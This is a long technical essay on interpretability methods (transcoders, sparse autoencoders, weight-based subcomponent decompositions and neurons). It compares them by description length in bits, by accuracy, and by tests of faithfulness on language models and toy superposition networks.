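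None of the three counts is a description length, and all three leave out the stored dictionary. The first two also treat a latent picked from a dictionary of 32,768 the same as one picked from 4,096. Total active parameters comes closest, since multiplying it by the bits per number gives the length of the message for a receiver who sees one position and has no dictionary. At 8 bits per number, that is about 0.8 million bits for the per-layer transcoders in the table and 3.9 million for the subcomponents.

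### Stored size

The model's four MLPs contain 4 × 2 × 768 × 3,072 ≈ 18.9 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with dictionaries of 4k and 32k latents. If these are sizes per layer, which is the usual meaning, the larger per-layer transcoders store

4 × 32,768 × 1,536 ≈ 201 million numbers

and the cross-layer ones store

(5 + 4 + 3 + 2) × 768 × 32,768 ≈ 352 million numbers

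These are about 11 and 19 times as many as the MLPs they replace. (If 32k were the total for all layers, the figures would be a quarter as large, still well above 18.9 million.)

The MLP subcomponents are harder to count because the published total of 9,972 living subcomponents includes those in attention. When Bushnaq and colleagues compare dictionary sizes with transcoders, they report 6,500 to 7,000 living subcomponents, probably because that count covers only the MLPs. If there are 7,000 MLP subcomponents, they would store 26.9 million numbers, about 1.4 times as many as the original matrices.

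How much this matters depends on *N*. The dictionary adds less than 1% to the list of active units once

*N* > 100 × (bits for the dictionary) / (bits per position for the list)

The table applies this at 8 bits per number, assuming 32 active latents per layer for every transcoder and 144 active MLP subcomponents. The 144 is a guess that gives the MLPs their proportional share of the 205 active subcomponents.

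| Explanation | Numbers stored | List, bits per position | Dictionary equals list at | Dictionary below 1% of list at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents | 26.9 million | 1,008 | 0.2 million positions | 21 million |
| Per-layer, 4k | 25.2 million | 1,075 | 0.2 million | 19 million |
| Per-layer, 32k | 201 million | 1,460 | 1.1 million | 110 million |
| Cross-layer, 4k | 44 million | 1,075 | 0.3 million | 33 million |
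| Cross-layer, 32k | 352 million | 1,460 | 1.9 million | 193 million |

With a few hundred million positions, the sizes of these dictionaries matter only if two lists are nearly the same length. If the larger per-layer dictionary shortened the list by only 10 bits per position, it would take 141 million positions to make up for its extra size.

A larger dictionary also has to shorten the list of latents, which is not guaranteed, because each of its latents takes more bits to name. The bits needed to name 128 latents from the 4k dictionaries are enough to name only about 90 from the 32k ones.

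### A worked comparison

Suppose three explanations of the four MLPs all stay within a tolerance of 0.42 nats. The first inputs are fairly realistic. Bushnaq and colleagues measured 0.32 to 0.42 nats for their subcomponents, and as little as 0.32 for per-layer transcoders trained for error-propagating replacement. The rest is assumed:

- The per-layer transcoders have 32,768 latents per layer, 32 of them active.
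- The subcomponents number 7,000, with 144 active.
- SAEs trained on the MLP outputs have the same dictionary size and number of active latents as the transcoders.
- Stored numbers take 8 bits, and transmitted values take 7.
- The dataset has 500 million positions, as many tokens as the transcoders were trained on.

The selectors are not counted. The last row is the original MLPs, treated as a single unit that is always active.

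| Explanation | Dictionary | Indices | Values | Total bits per position | Active numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on MLP outputs | 1.6 | 1,460 | 896 | 2,357 | 98,304 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 3.2 | 1,460 | 0 | 1,463 | 196,608 |
| Subcomponents | 0.4 | 1,008 | 0 | 1,008 | 552,960 |
| Original MLPs | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 18,874,368 |

The subcomponents have the shortest message of the three decompositions. This ranking does not depend on the guess of 144. Even if all 205 active subcomponents belonged to the MLPs, the list would take about 1,330 bits, still less than the transcoders' 1,460. The number of active latents matters more. Transcoders would match the subcomponents' message length if they met the tolerance with about 21 active latents per layer. Plain neurons would match it if about 126 of the model's 12,288 were enough at each position.

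Including the selectors in the description length reverses the ranking. The transcoders' read directions are already in the dictionary, so the receiver can use them to select the latents, and the whole message takes 3.2 bits per position. For the receiver to select subcomponents, the message must also include the causal importance network and the original MLPs, which brings the total to 9.4 bits per position.

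The original MLPs have the shortest total description under either rule, as well as perfect accuracy. A receiver who has the text and only wants the predictions has no use for a decomposition. A decomposition is meant to let a reader look at less machinery at each position, and the total description length doesn't measure that. Bushnaq and colleagues solve the same problem, when grouping subcomponents, by adding α bits for every active rank. When units differ in size, we should add bits for every active number instead.

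| Charge for active numbers | Lowest total |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 bit per 18,200 | Original MLPs |
| From 1 bit per 18,200 to 1 per 783 | Subcomponents |
| From 1 bit per 783 to 1 per 110 | Per-layer transcoders |
| More than 1 bit per 110 | SAEs |

If each subcomponent has 3,840 numbers, subcomponents win when α is between about 0.2 and 4.9 bits. The SAEs win at the highest values of α because their message includes the latents' values but not the read directions. This gives the reader less to look at, but no information about how the MLPs computed those values.

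## Comparisons that have been run, and what they found

The worked comparison in bits used an assumed number of active units for each explanation. Several groups have measured this number by running two decompositions on the same network, but almost all of them counted units instead of bits. The only measured comparison in bits is between two ways of describing activations. No published work seems to compare an SAE with a weight decomposition in bits.

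### Weight components against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs of their language model at once, either with the subcomponents from their weight decomposition or with transcoders, and measured how much the cross-entropy loss increased. Each method was trained in its usual way, the transcoders to match the output of each MLP and the subcomponents to preserve the predictions of the whole network.

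The subcomponents dominated per-layer and cross-layer transcoders under all three ways of counting active units, including total active parameters, the count least favorable to the subcomponents.

But the test is based on the network's predictions, and only the subcomponents had been trained on those. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders to minimize the KL divergence from the original predictions, with *k* = 8, 16 or 32 active latents per layer. They trained some on clean inputs and others with error propagation. The table gives the CE degradation in nats for per-layer transcoders and for the subcomponents with a causal importance above 0.

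| Explanation | Tested as trained | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at *k* = 32, 0.23 at *k* = 16 | 2.9 to 3.5 with error propagation |
| Transcoders trained with error propagation | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 on clean inputs |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 for one layer | 0.56 to 0.99 for all four |
| Subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

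With matched training, the subcomponents no longer dominate the transcoders. On clean inputs, transcoders with 16 active latents per layer degrade slightly more than half as much as the subcomponents. With error propagation, the best transcoders degrade about as much as the subcomponents. But when the protocol changes, the transcoders' degradation rises by a factor of 5 to 20, while the subcomponents' degradation barely changes. Cross-layer transcoders show the same pattern.

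So the training objective and the replacement protocol together determine which method ranks first. The comparison also slightly disadvantages the subcomponents, because they were trained to work with the attention matrices partly masked too, while the transcoders only had to replace MLPs.

### Do the transcoders correct each other's errors?

Bushnaq and colleagues think transcoders trained together learn to compensate for each other's errors. They regard the greater degradation from the subcomponents as an expected consequence of being faithful to the network.

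The transcoders trained one layer at a time provide a check, because they could not have learned such compensation. If their errors simply add up, replacing all four MLPs should do about four times as much damage as replacing one, or 0.52 to 0.76 nats. The measured range is 0.56 to 0.99 nats, slightly more but far below 2.9. These transcoders were also never trained on inputs containing another transcoder's errors, so unfamiliar inputs are probably not enough to explain the collapse of the ones trained together, which supports the compensation theory.

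The last of the transcoders trained on clean inputs reads a residual stream that contains everything the original first three MLPs wrote. It may be copying some of this into its output to repair the damage done by the earlier transcoders, whether or not the MLP it replaces does anything similar. That would explain why these transcoders reach 0.18 while the ones trained with error propagation reach only 0.32, and why they fail so badly without the clean activations. If so, the 0.18 depends on information that a receiver without the original network would not have, and it shouldn't count against the subcomponents in a comparison of description lengths.

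The subcomponents' stability needs a closer look as well. An imperfect copy of the MLPs should do less damage when it replaces one MLP than when it replaces four. The subcomponents' degradation is at least 0.32 for a single MLP, averaged over the layers, and at most 0.42 for all four. Adding up the single-layer errors would give about 1.3. Stranger still, the decomposition of all 24 matrices, attention included, had a degradation of only 0.23 with the same threshold on causal importance. (The two measurements may differ in the text they used.)

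So some of the subcomponents' errors seem to cancel out between layers, unless every layer loses much the same information. Either way, stable scores across protocols are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear. Training on random masks covers many combinations of replaced and intact matrices, so it could teach the subcomponents to do fairly well under all three protocols without copying any one MLP closely. There is some evidence that this effect is not large, since the subcomponents' error on hidden activations was 0.41 under random masks, compared with 0.33 when Bushnaq and colleagues trained on that error directly.

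Training on the output also changes which units the transcoders find. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method twice from different random starting points, matched every unit to the most similar one in the other run, and averaged the cosine similarities. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 with their usual training but only 0.44 when trained on the output. Cross-layer transcoders fell from 0.61 to 0.35. The subcomponents scored 0.48 for their write directions and 0.52 for their read directions. The transcoders trained on the output were more accurate, but they were much less reproducible than those trained the usual way and no more reproducible than the subcomponents.

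A related test looked for feature splitting. A split dictionary eight times as large needs three more bits for every index without describing anything new. In the per-layer transcoders, 57% of latents from a 4k dictionary had more than one match in a 32k dictionary, where a match means a cosine similarity above 0.5. For subcomponents, the figure was 2.7% between a small decomposition and one eight times as large. The lower figure is weak evidence for the subcomponents, because the average best match between two runs of the weight decomposition in the seed test was below 0.5. Subcomponents would therefore rarely have two matches even if splitting were common.

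### Blocks of directions against single directions

Fel and colleagues came closest to measuring description length in true bits. They decomposed the last-layer activations of the image model DINOv3, which have 768 numbers each, into blocks of 1 to 32 directions. A block of one direction is an ordinary latent, so the SAE is one end of the range. They trained 288 versions, using three training methods, 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, and 8 to 64 active blocks, but left out the largest combinations.

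Their code counts the choice of active blocks exactly. For the values inside a block, it uses the rate-distortion formula for a Gaussian variable. With a tolerance of δ, a coordinate with variance σ² takes

½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits

if σ² is larger than δ, and no bits otherwise. A coordinate whose variance is 16 times the tolerance takes two bits. The same formula applies to each direction of the residual. These are the lengths an ideal code would reach if the values were Gaussian, so no one has actually built the message.

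At a distortion of 0.2, the level that image classification and segmentation could tolerate, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions when the directions within each block had to be perpendicular. These blocks beat single directions at every dictionary size and number of active blocks, though the best block size fell slightly as dictionaries grew. When the directions did not have to be perpendicular, the best size was between one and three, so in some settings no block did better than a single direction. The third method, which shrinks weak blocks toward zero instead of keeping a fixed number, did best with the largest blocks but left more to the residual. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and the grid is coarse, and they trust only the direction of the effect.

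There are two reasons to be careful about even the direction of the difference. First, the plots hold the number of blocks fixed, so a code with blocks of four has four times as many directions and active coordinates as the SAE it is compared with. The description length includes the bits for all of these, so the comparison is legitimate, but the SAE might do better with a larger dictionary. A more even comparison would be between 8 active blocks of four out of 8,192 and 32 active single directions out of 32,768, and the grid includes both.

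The second reason is a change to the formula. To avoid jumps when a variance crosses the tolerance, Fel and colleagues calculated

½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ)

instead. The two versions agree when σ² is much larger than δ, but not near the tolerance. Suppose an explanation just meets the tolerance, with a residual variance of δ in each of the 768 directions. Under the first formula, the residual takes no bits. Under the second, it takes half a bit per direction, or 384 bits. Halving the residual then saves another 159 bits, although the explanation was already accurate enough. Larger blocks usually leave a smaller residual at a fixed number of active blocks, so the smooth formula should favor them somewhat. (This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes an evenly spread residual.)

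Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions a block uses. By one measure, the stable rank, the average settled between two and four even when blocks had 16 directions available, which agrees well with the description lengths. By another, the effective rank, which gives less weight to the strongest direction, two of the three methods used 60 to 66% of a 16-direction block, or about ten dimensions. The claim that a typical concept in DINOv3 has about three dimensions therefore depends on how weak a direction can be and still count as a dimension.

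These results all compare descriptions of activations by members of one family. The SAEs are the family's single-direction versions, trained on the same schedule, so the comparison isolates the effect of block size. It is weaker evidence of how blocks would compare with the best separately trained SAEs.

### Transcoders against SAEs, and against each other

*DifFRACT* compares transcoders and SAEs at three depths of the image generator FLUX.1, separately for the parts that process the image and the text prompt. The transcoders and SAEs have the same architecture and training, and both reconstruct an MLP's output. In all six settings, the transcoders had similar or slightly lower error at the same L0. The comparison used only three models per curve and measured error in the MLP's output, not in the finished image.

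*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders with SAEs on a model built so that the correct dictionary is known. The transcoders did better on every measure in every setting tried, even though the SAEs read the output they had to reconstruct and had dictionaries large enough to contain the correct one exactly. The transcoders still did better when they used a different number of active latents from the model, so their advantage did not come simply from having the same form as the model.

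Counting bits would widen the gap if the receiver has the MLP's input, because the sender then has to transmit latent values for the SAE but not for the transcoder. At the sizes in the earlier worked comparison, a transcoder latent takes about 11.4 bits and an SAE latent about 18.4. A tie at equal L0 would therefore become a clear win for the transcoder, and an SAE would need over a third fewer active latents to match the transcoder's bit count.

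In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* compared four ways of choosing the active latents in cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer language model. Each transcoder has 32,768 latents per layer. The error is the fraction of variance unexplained, averaged over layers.

| Selection method | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, a learned threshold per latent | 452 | 32.2% |
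| Per-layer, the top 10 in every layer | 360 | 27.6% |
| Cross-layer, the top 360 over all layers | 360 | 27.1% |
| Batch, during training | 360 | 27.0% |
| Batch, in use | 289 | 29.0% |

The batch method picks the strongest latents across a batch of tokens. At test time there is no such batch, so fixed thresholds replace it, and these are too high for rare latents. This raises the error but also cuts the number of active latents by a fifth. The batch and cross-layer methods are therefore at different points on the frontier, so the last row doesn't show that the batch method is worse. Bushnaq and colleagues also used batch selection for their transcoders, so some of their results may depend on how they chose latents at test time.

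The cross-layer method improves on the per-layer one by using more latents where reconstruction is hard, with about 14 in the 16th layer and fewer than one in the last. This takes about 100 more bits per token, because naming any 360 of the 1.2 million latents takes about 4,720 bits, while naming ten in each of 36 layers takes about 4,620. With those extra bits, the per-layer method could name about eight more latents. Judging by the difference between 289 and 360 active latents in the table, eight more would lower the unexplained variance by about 0.2 points. The actual gap between the methods is 0.57 points, so the cross-layer method probably stays ahead once the bits are counted, though by less. However, it reconstructs the last nine layers worse than the per-layer method does, and a measure based on the network's output might weigh those layers differently.

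### Plain neurons

Neurons are the baseline that every learned dictionary should beat, because they are already part of the network. Ameisen and colleagues found earlier that keeping only the most active neurons gave worse reconstruction and predictions than using transcoders. Two recent studies tested neurons under more favorable conditions.

In the verb-agreement test by Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce and Stanford, about 200 neurons matched SAE latents, but this depended on the method used to pick units. With integrated gradients, a standard method that averages gradients along a path between two inputs, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents. The gap closed with RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations and needs only one backward pass. An earlier comparison that used integrated gradients for both neurons and SAE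 latents would have concluded that SAEs give simpler explanations, even though part of the difference came from the selection method.

Arora and colleagues counted units rather than bits, but their numbers allow a rough conversion. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and SAEs of the size they used have about a million latents over all layers. Naming 200 units takes about 2,520 bits for neurons and 2,750 for latents. Error terms, which they allowed in the SAE circuits as single units, make a bigger difference. Each error term in this model is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which takes about 32,800 bits at eight bits per number, twelve times as many as naming all 200 latents. The neuron circuit would therefore have the shorter description wherever the SAE circuit needs even one error term.

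Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested neurons as a replacement for whole MLPs on ordinary text. They kept the *k* neurons with the largest activations in each layer, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. Without adjustment, the results on Gemma 3 4B were very poor, with reconstruction worse than always predicting the average. They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the output of the neurons they kept. This brought KL divergence below that of published transcoders on every model they compared, but reconstruction error stayed higher.

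The ranking thus depends on whether one scores reconstruction or predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behavior. That may be right, but their experiment has the same flaw as the first comparison between subcomponents and transcoders. They trained the correction partly on KL divergence, using text from the same dataset as the test, but didn't train the transcoders further. Bushnaq and colleagues' results show how much training on the output can improve a transcoder. Until someone trains transcoders the same way, we can't tell how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the neurons rather than the training.

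The correction does not increase the number of active units, because one can multiply it into the neurons' write directions. The resulting units read exactly as the original neurons do but write somewhat differently. A second correction, a linear map straight from the MLP's input to its output, closed some or all of the gap in reconstruction, depending on the model, but did not improve KL divergence. L0 does not count this map, although it is always active and has 6.6 million parameters per layer in Gemma 3 4B, compared with about half a million in 64 active neurons.

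Each neuron takes fewer bits to name than a transcoder latent because the neuron dictionary is smaller. Naming 64 of the 20,480 signed neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B takes about 620 bits, which is enough to name only about 45 latents from a transcoder with 262,144. But the sender has to select the neurons, because a receiver who wanted to find the top 64 would have to compute all of them, and could then run the original MLP with no error.

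Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that transcoder latents and neurons overlap. They call a latent a neuron feature if both its read and write directions closely match those of a single neuron. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37% in the largest, but accounted for 58 to 83% of all activations. They were rare in early layers. They were also more reproducible than other latents. In the smallest dictionary tested on one layer, 9,800 latents reappeared when training started from a different random seed, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. A dictionary 32 times larger added only about 12,000 more reproducible latents.

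So comparing transcoders with neurons in late layers partly means comparing the same units. To see which latents reflect what the MLP does, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3 both for the whole transcoder and for its neuron features alone, but only 0.05 for all the other latents. Even 0.3 is low, and a Jacobian doesn't measure the effect of large changes, such as removing a unit.

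Learned dictionaries still have a clear advantage over neurons for narrow concepts. Among 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder latent responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons.

### Converting the counts to bits

The results for subcomponents and transcoders can be roughly compared in bits. The next table gives the bits needed to name the active units for two possible transcoder dictionaries, under the same assumptions as the earlier worked comparison, with 144 active subcomponents out of 7,000. It also assumes that the best result with error propagation came from the transcoders with 32 active latents.

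| Explanation | Bits per position, 4,096 latents per layer | Bits per position, 32,768 latents per layer | CE degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders on clean inputs, *k* = 16 | 600 | 792 | 0.23 |
| Transcoders on clean inputs, *k* = 32 | 1,075 | 1,460 | 0.18 |
| Transcoders with error propagation, *k* = 32 | 1,075 | 1,460 | 0.32 |
| Subcomponents, either protocol | 1,008 | 1,008 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

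On clean inputs, the transcoders with 16 active latents have a shorter message and are more accurate than the subcomponents, whichever dictionary they use. With error propagation, the appropriate protocol for a receiver without the original MLPs, the subcomponents have the shorter message, by 6% or 31% depending on the dictionary, but may be less accurate. If the message covers hundreds of millions of positions, storing the dictionaries adds too little length to affect these comparisons.

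Adding SAEs to this table would require training them on the outputs of the same four MLPs and measuring the loss with all four replaced. Neurons could be added without training, by testing how many have to stay active in each layer.

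## Testing whether a good score means a true explanation

An explanation can reach the frontier and still be false. Accuracy measures whether its outputs match the network's, and description length measures how long it is. A mechanistically faithful explanation must also compute the outputs in the way the network does, which neither score measures. To test faithfulness, researchers intervene on the explanation in ways its score did not cover, or they decompose networks whose parts they already know.

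### Two false explanations with good scores

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that someone could build without looking inside the network. For every datapoint *x*, make up a low-rank component θₓ that produces the network's output on *x*. Mark it as needed on *x* and unneeded everywhere else. Then add one more component,

θ* − Σ θₓ

which makes everything add up to the original weights θ*, and mark it as never needed. This decomposition is exact on the training data and uses one component per input, but it is a lookup table.

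Suppose a layer passes two numbers through unchanged, so its weight matrix is the 2 × 2 identity. A true decomposition has two rank-one pieces, and nearly every input needs both. Suppose also that there are 100 training inputs of length 1, with directions spread evenly over a half circle. A rival decomposition has one piece for each input *u*, the rank-one matrix *uu*ᵀ, which maps *u* to itself. These 100 pieces add up to 50 times the identity, so the decomposition also needs a remainder of −49 times the identity to match the weight matrix. Each training input now needs only one piece instead of two, with no loss of accuracy.

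Counting the bits in the dictionary is enough to rule out this lookup table in a real network. In the four-layer language model, a single rank-one piece of an MLP matrix has 3,840 numbers, or about 30,700 bits at 8 bits per number. If each piece serves only one position, no other position shares those bits. The genuine decomposition needs about 2,720 bits per position to name its active subcomponents, and its dictionary adds less than one bit per position when spread over a billion positions. But a plot of accuracy against active units leaves out the dictionary, so the lookup table would look better on that plot.

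A second cheat, the expert networks with a remainder that Braun and colleagues imagined, gets past the dictionary count too. Suppose there are 100 experts with 200,000 numbers each. Naming the right one takes 6.6 bits per position, and storing all of them along with the remainder adds about 0.4 bits over a billion positions. The total of 7 bits is almost 400 times shorter than the honest list. Even a charge for every active number would not help, because an expert has 200,000 and the 205 active subcomponents have at least 315,000. (Nobody has trained such experts for this model, and 200,000 numbers may be too few for some tasks. The point is that nothing in the score rules them out.)

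### Switching the unused parts back on

Both cheats work when only the listed component is on. They also work when everything is on, because the sum is then the original network. They fail in between, as the identity example shows:

| Parts on besides the listed piece | Output for input *u* |
|---|---|
| None | *u* |
| The other 99 pieces and the remainder | *u* |
| The other 99 pieces | 50*u* |
| The remainder | −48*u* |

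If we set every unlisted part to a random strength between 0 and 1, the output is right on average, but its error is typically about 14 times the length of *u*. The true decomposition avoids this error because it lists both of its pieces, so there are no unlisted parts to vary.

This is why, in a weight decomposition, removing any combination of the unneeded components must leave the output unchanged. The expert networks fail this test for the same reason the lookup table does.

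The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of components *S*₁ explains the output on input *x*₁ and another set *S*₂ explains the output on *x*₂. If unneeded components are harmless, the network with both sets switched on should still give the right output on both inputs. Researchers could then build an account of bracket closing, for example, from explanations of single sentences. This fails in the lookup table. When two inputs have directions 45 degrees apart, switching on both of their pieces makes the output for either input 58% too long and 18 degrees off the correct direction.

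A milder version of the problem turned up in the four-layer model. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction when all the others are off, and found one with 14 members. When they let an optimizer switch the other subcomponents partly back on, the prediction failed completely. For the same bracket at an earlier point in the text, a search that included such interference kept 162 subcomponents. Naming 14 subcomponents takes about 190 bits and naming 162 takes about 2,150, so a comparison by accuracy and length alone would favor the short list. The short list is more incomplete than false, since removing just two of its members from the original network lowers the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.046.

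This test doesn't work in the same form for transcoders, because their latents don't add up to the network's weights. The nearest equivalent is to change the replacement protocol, and the jointly trained transcoders did badly when it was changed.

### How well the 2026 decomposition holds up

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their finished decomposition on 128 texts of 512 tokens each. They used an optimizer to search for the most harmful masks and measured the KL divergence from the original network. Running the optimizer for more steps gives it more chances to find a harmful combination of mask values.

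| Optimization steps | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A network that guessed uniformly among the 50,277 tokens would have a KL divergence of roughly 8 nats, if the original model's probabilities are about as uncertain as its loss of 2.71 suggests. Varying only the parts that the decomposition marks as not fully needed leaves the network better than guessing after 80 steps. After 160, it is far worse than guessing because it confidently predicts the wrong tokens.

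After 20 search steps, the damaged network still writes text that makes some sense. The adversarial term in the training loss seems to help, since decompositions trained without it had masks that made the network do worse than random guessing. But longer searches find such masks in the new decomposition too.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be the wrong goal, because an optimizer could add up the harmless noise of idle circuits. To pass every such test, a decomposition would have to list the idle circuits as needed, which would make its descriptions much longer for very little gain. They concede that the shorter description is only mostly faithful, because the idle circuits affect the output slightly. But the cases where this matters are exponentially rare. With 1,000 idle circuits, switching each on or off by coin toss would produce the worst combination once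 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries.

I doubt that the noise argument covers the whole table.

The harmless noise has different signs on different texts, so an optimizer can add it up only by tailoring its masks to each text. In this test, it had to use one set of masks for all 128 texts. A KL divergence of 40 under shared masks therefore looks more like a fault in the decomposition than like tuned noise. However, tens of thousands of mask values could still overfit 128 texts. Applying the same masks to new texts would show whether they did.

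They suggest a practical standard instead, based on the removals someone would actually want to make. To erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, an engineer might remove the subcomponents that matter only in biological texts. Other texts should be unaffected, and this choice is very unlikely to line up the noise on them by chance. The standard is reasonable for editing, but it makes faithfulness depend on the intended use and doesn't produce a number to report alongside a description length.

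The test may also be too strict because the optimizer can remove one subcomponent without the other when both belong to the same mechanism, which nobody needs to do. Grouping such subcomponents before the test would give the optimizer fewer combinations to choose from.

### Spare capacity and new random seeds

Another check is to give a method more units than it needs, because a lookup table grows whenever it has more room. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number alive, meaning active at least once in a million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and accuracy and sparsity hardly changed. In transcoders with 4k and 32k latents, nearly all the latents were alive, so the number in use grew with the dictionary.

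The earlier count of multiple matches (57.0% for per-layer transcoders, 2.7% for subcomponents) suggests that the growth does not come from features the small transcoders missed. The pattern held for similarity thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

The number of parts is stable, but the parts themselves mostly change from run to run, so the stable number is not good evidence that they are the true parts. When write and read directions are matched separately, subcomponents from runs with different random seeds match at only about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained one layer at a time. Matching the two directions together, as whole rank-one matrices, gives only 0.28, and grouping the subcomponents into larger components raises this to 0.32. Untrained rank-one pieces match at 0.01, so the runs do find something in common, but a typical subcomponent from one run has no close counterpart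 in another.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. Networks may have many equally good solutions, and they think a network may also have a whole space of faithful decompositions. If so, failing the seed test does not show that a decomposition is false, but it does mean we can't call its parts *the* mechanisms of the network.

Passing the test also proves little. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, gives essentially the same pieces every time, but never more pieces than the rank of the matrix. For a network that stores five features in two dimensions, it would find only two pieces on every run.

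### Toy networks with known parts

That network is a standard toy model of superposition. It squeezes sparse inputs through a narrow layer and rebuilds them:

*x̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

If only one input feature is active, only one column of *W* matters, so the columns are the natural parts. Braun and colleagues checked whether APD, their first weight decomposition method, finds them. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the test with SPD and added a harder version with an identity matrix inserted in the narrow layer. In the table, a direction score of 1 means every column has a component pointing in exactly the same direction, and a size of 1 means the component also has the right length.

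| Toy model | APD direction | APD size | SPD direction | SPD size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity | failed | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity | failed | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The identity matrix is a direct test for the lookup-table cheat. A transcoder could keep splitting this layer into narrower latents. In the smaller model, SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the identity matrix and used two, the fewest that can add up to it.

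These are real successes, but the researchers knew the answer when they chose their settings. APD worked only for a narrow range of settings, and even then, the smallest model needed a special adjustment. The test is also partly circular, because the columns count as the true parts for the same reasons that APD and SPD would favor them: they add up to *W*, are simple, and are enough on their own when one feature is active. The test therefore shows that the methods can find the best decomposition by their own standard, but not that the standard is right.

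The next toy model was more problematic. It has 100 inputs and 50 neurons, and is trained to compute *x* + ReLU(*x*) for every input. A network that used each neuron for one function could compute only 50 of the 100 functions. The trained network did better than that, so Braun and colleagues interpreted it as computing all 100 functions with 50 neurons, which they called compressed computation. APD found 100 components, one per function. Removing half of the components at random, while keeping those for the active inputs, usually changed the output little. However, some components also carried part of a second function.

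On the same network, SPD split the MLP's first matrix into 100 pieces, as APD had, but treated the second matrix as a single rank-50 part active on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD's 100 pieces for the second matrix were wrong, and attributed the error to a poor choice of the number of active components. They had not been sure beforehand which answer to expect. The APD paper had reported that its method recovered the true mechanisms, but the SPD paper revised both the method and the account of those mechanisms.

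SPD can fail in the same way. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the penalty on active subcomponents too high, it also split the second matrix into roughly one piece per input. A higher penalty favors shorter, less accurate descriptions, so whether SPD found the right decomposition depended on where it sat on that trade-off. The problem was detectable here because the loss was high whenever the penalty was too strong. Someone decomposing an unfamiliar network might notice such a jump in the loss, but couldn't confirm what it meant without knowing the correct decomposition.

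In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (June 2025), Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues questioned whether the network computes 100 functions at all. The network stores its 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. Two such directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so a little of each input leaks into the others on the way to the output. The MLP therefore has to both compute the ReLU functions and deal with this leakage. Bhagat and colleagues separated the two tasks and found that the network's advantage over the simple solution grew with the amount of leakage and vanished when there was none.

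The 100 pieces of the first matrix could still be correct. When only one input is active, only the weights that read that input matter, whatever the neurons do with the result. A decomposition with one piece per input would therefore suit almost any first matrix trained or tested on such sparse data, so finding the 100 pieces was weak evidence that the network computed 100 functions. Both decompositions accurately described which weights each input uses, but neither revealed that the network was partly correcting for noise.

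Spreading the neurons over several layers made the task harder. APD made more errors with two layers and had difficulty with more than two. SPD handled 102 functions in three layers, although its results for the deeper models depended on the random seed.

### Known shapes and known neurons

Fel and colleagues tested their blocks of directions on artificial data. They generated points on circles, spheres, rings and straight lines, placed each shape along its own random directions in a larger space, and made each datapoint by adding together points from a few shapes. They then matched each shape to the block that best predicted whether it was present and measured how much of the shape's variance the block recovered.

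| Method | Variance recovered |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.99 |
| Three kinds of block code | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| SMixAE, another method with multidimensional units | 0.71 |
| SAE | 0.53 |
| MFA, a mixture of subspaces | 0.38 |

MFA assumes that each datapoint comes from one subspace, but each datapoint here is a sum of several. Changing MFA to add its subspaces together raised its score to 0.88, and a similar change raised SMixAE's to 0.85. So a wrong assumption about how parts combine can lower the score as much as a wrong choice of parts.

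The SAE's score is harder to interpret. A single direction can capture at most half the variance of an evenly covered circle, or a third of the variance of an evenly covered sphere. So if the measure matches each shape to one latent, an SAE would score poorly even if its latents together described every shape perfectly. The data also follow exactly the model from which Fel and colleagues derived their block codes. The experiment therefore shows that block codes work when data fit that model, but not whether real activations fit it.

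It also measured recovery, not description length, but a simple calculation suggests that description length would give the same ranking here. Suppose there are 100 possible circles, with one active at a time. A block code needs log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits to name the circle. An SAE whose latents can't be negative needs four latents per circle, one for each direction along each axis, and usually two are active. Naming two of 400 latents takes 16.3 bits, but the choice of latents also gives the signs of the two coordinates, which saves 2 bits. The block code, which has the right units, is therefore about 7.6 bits shorter at the same accuracy.

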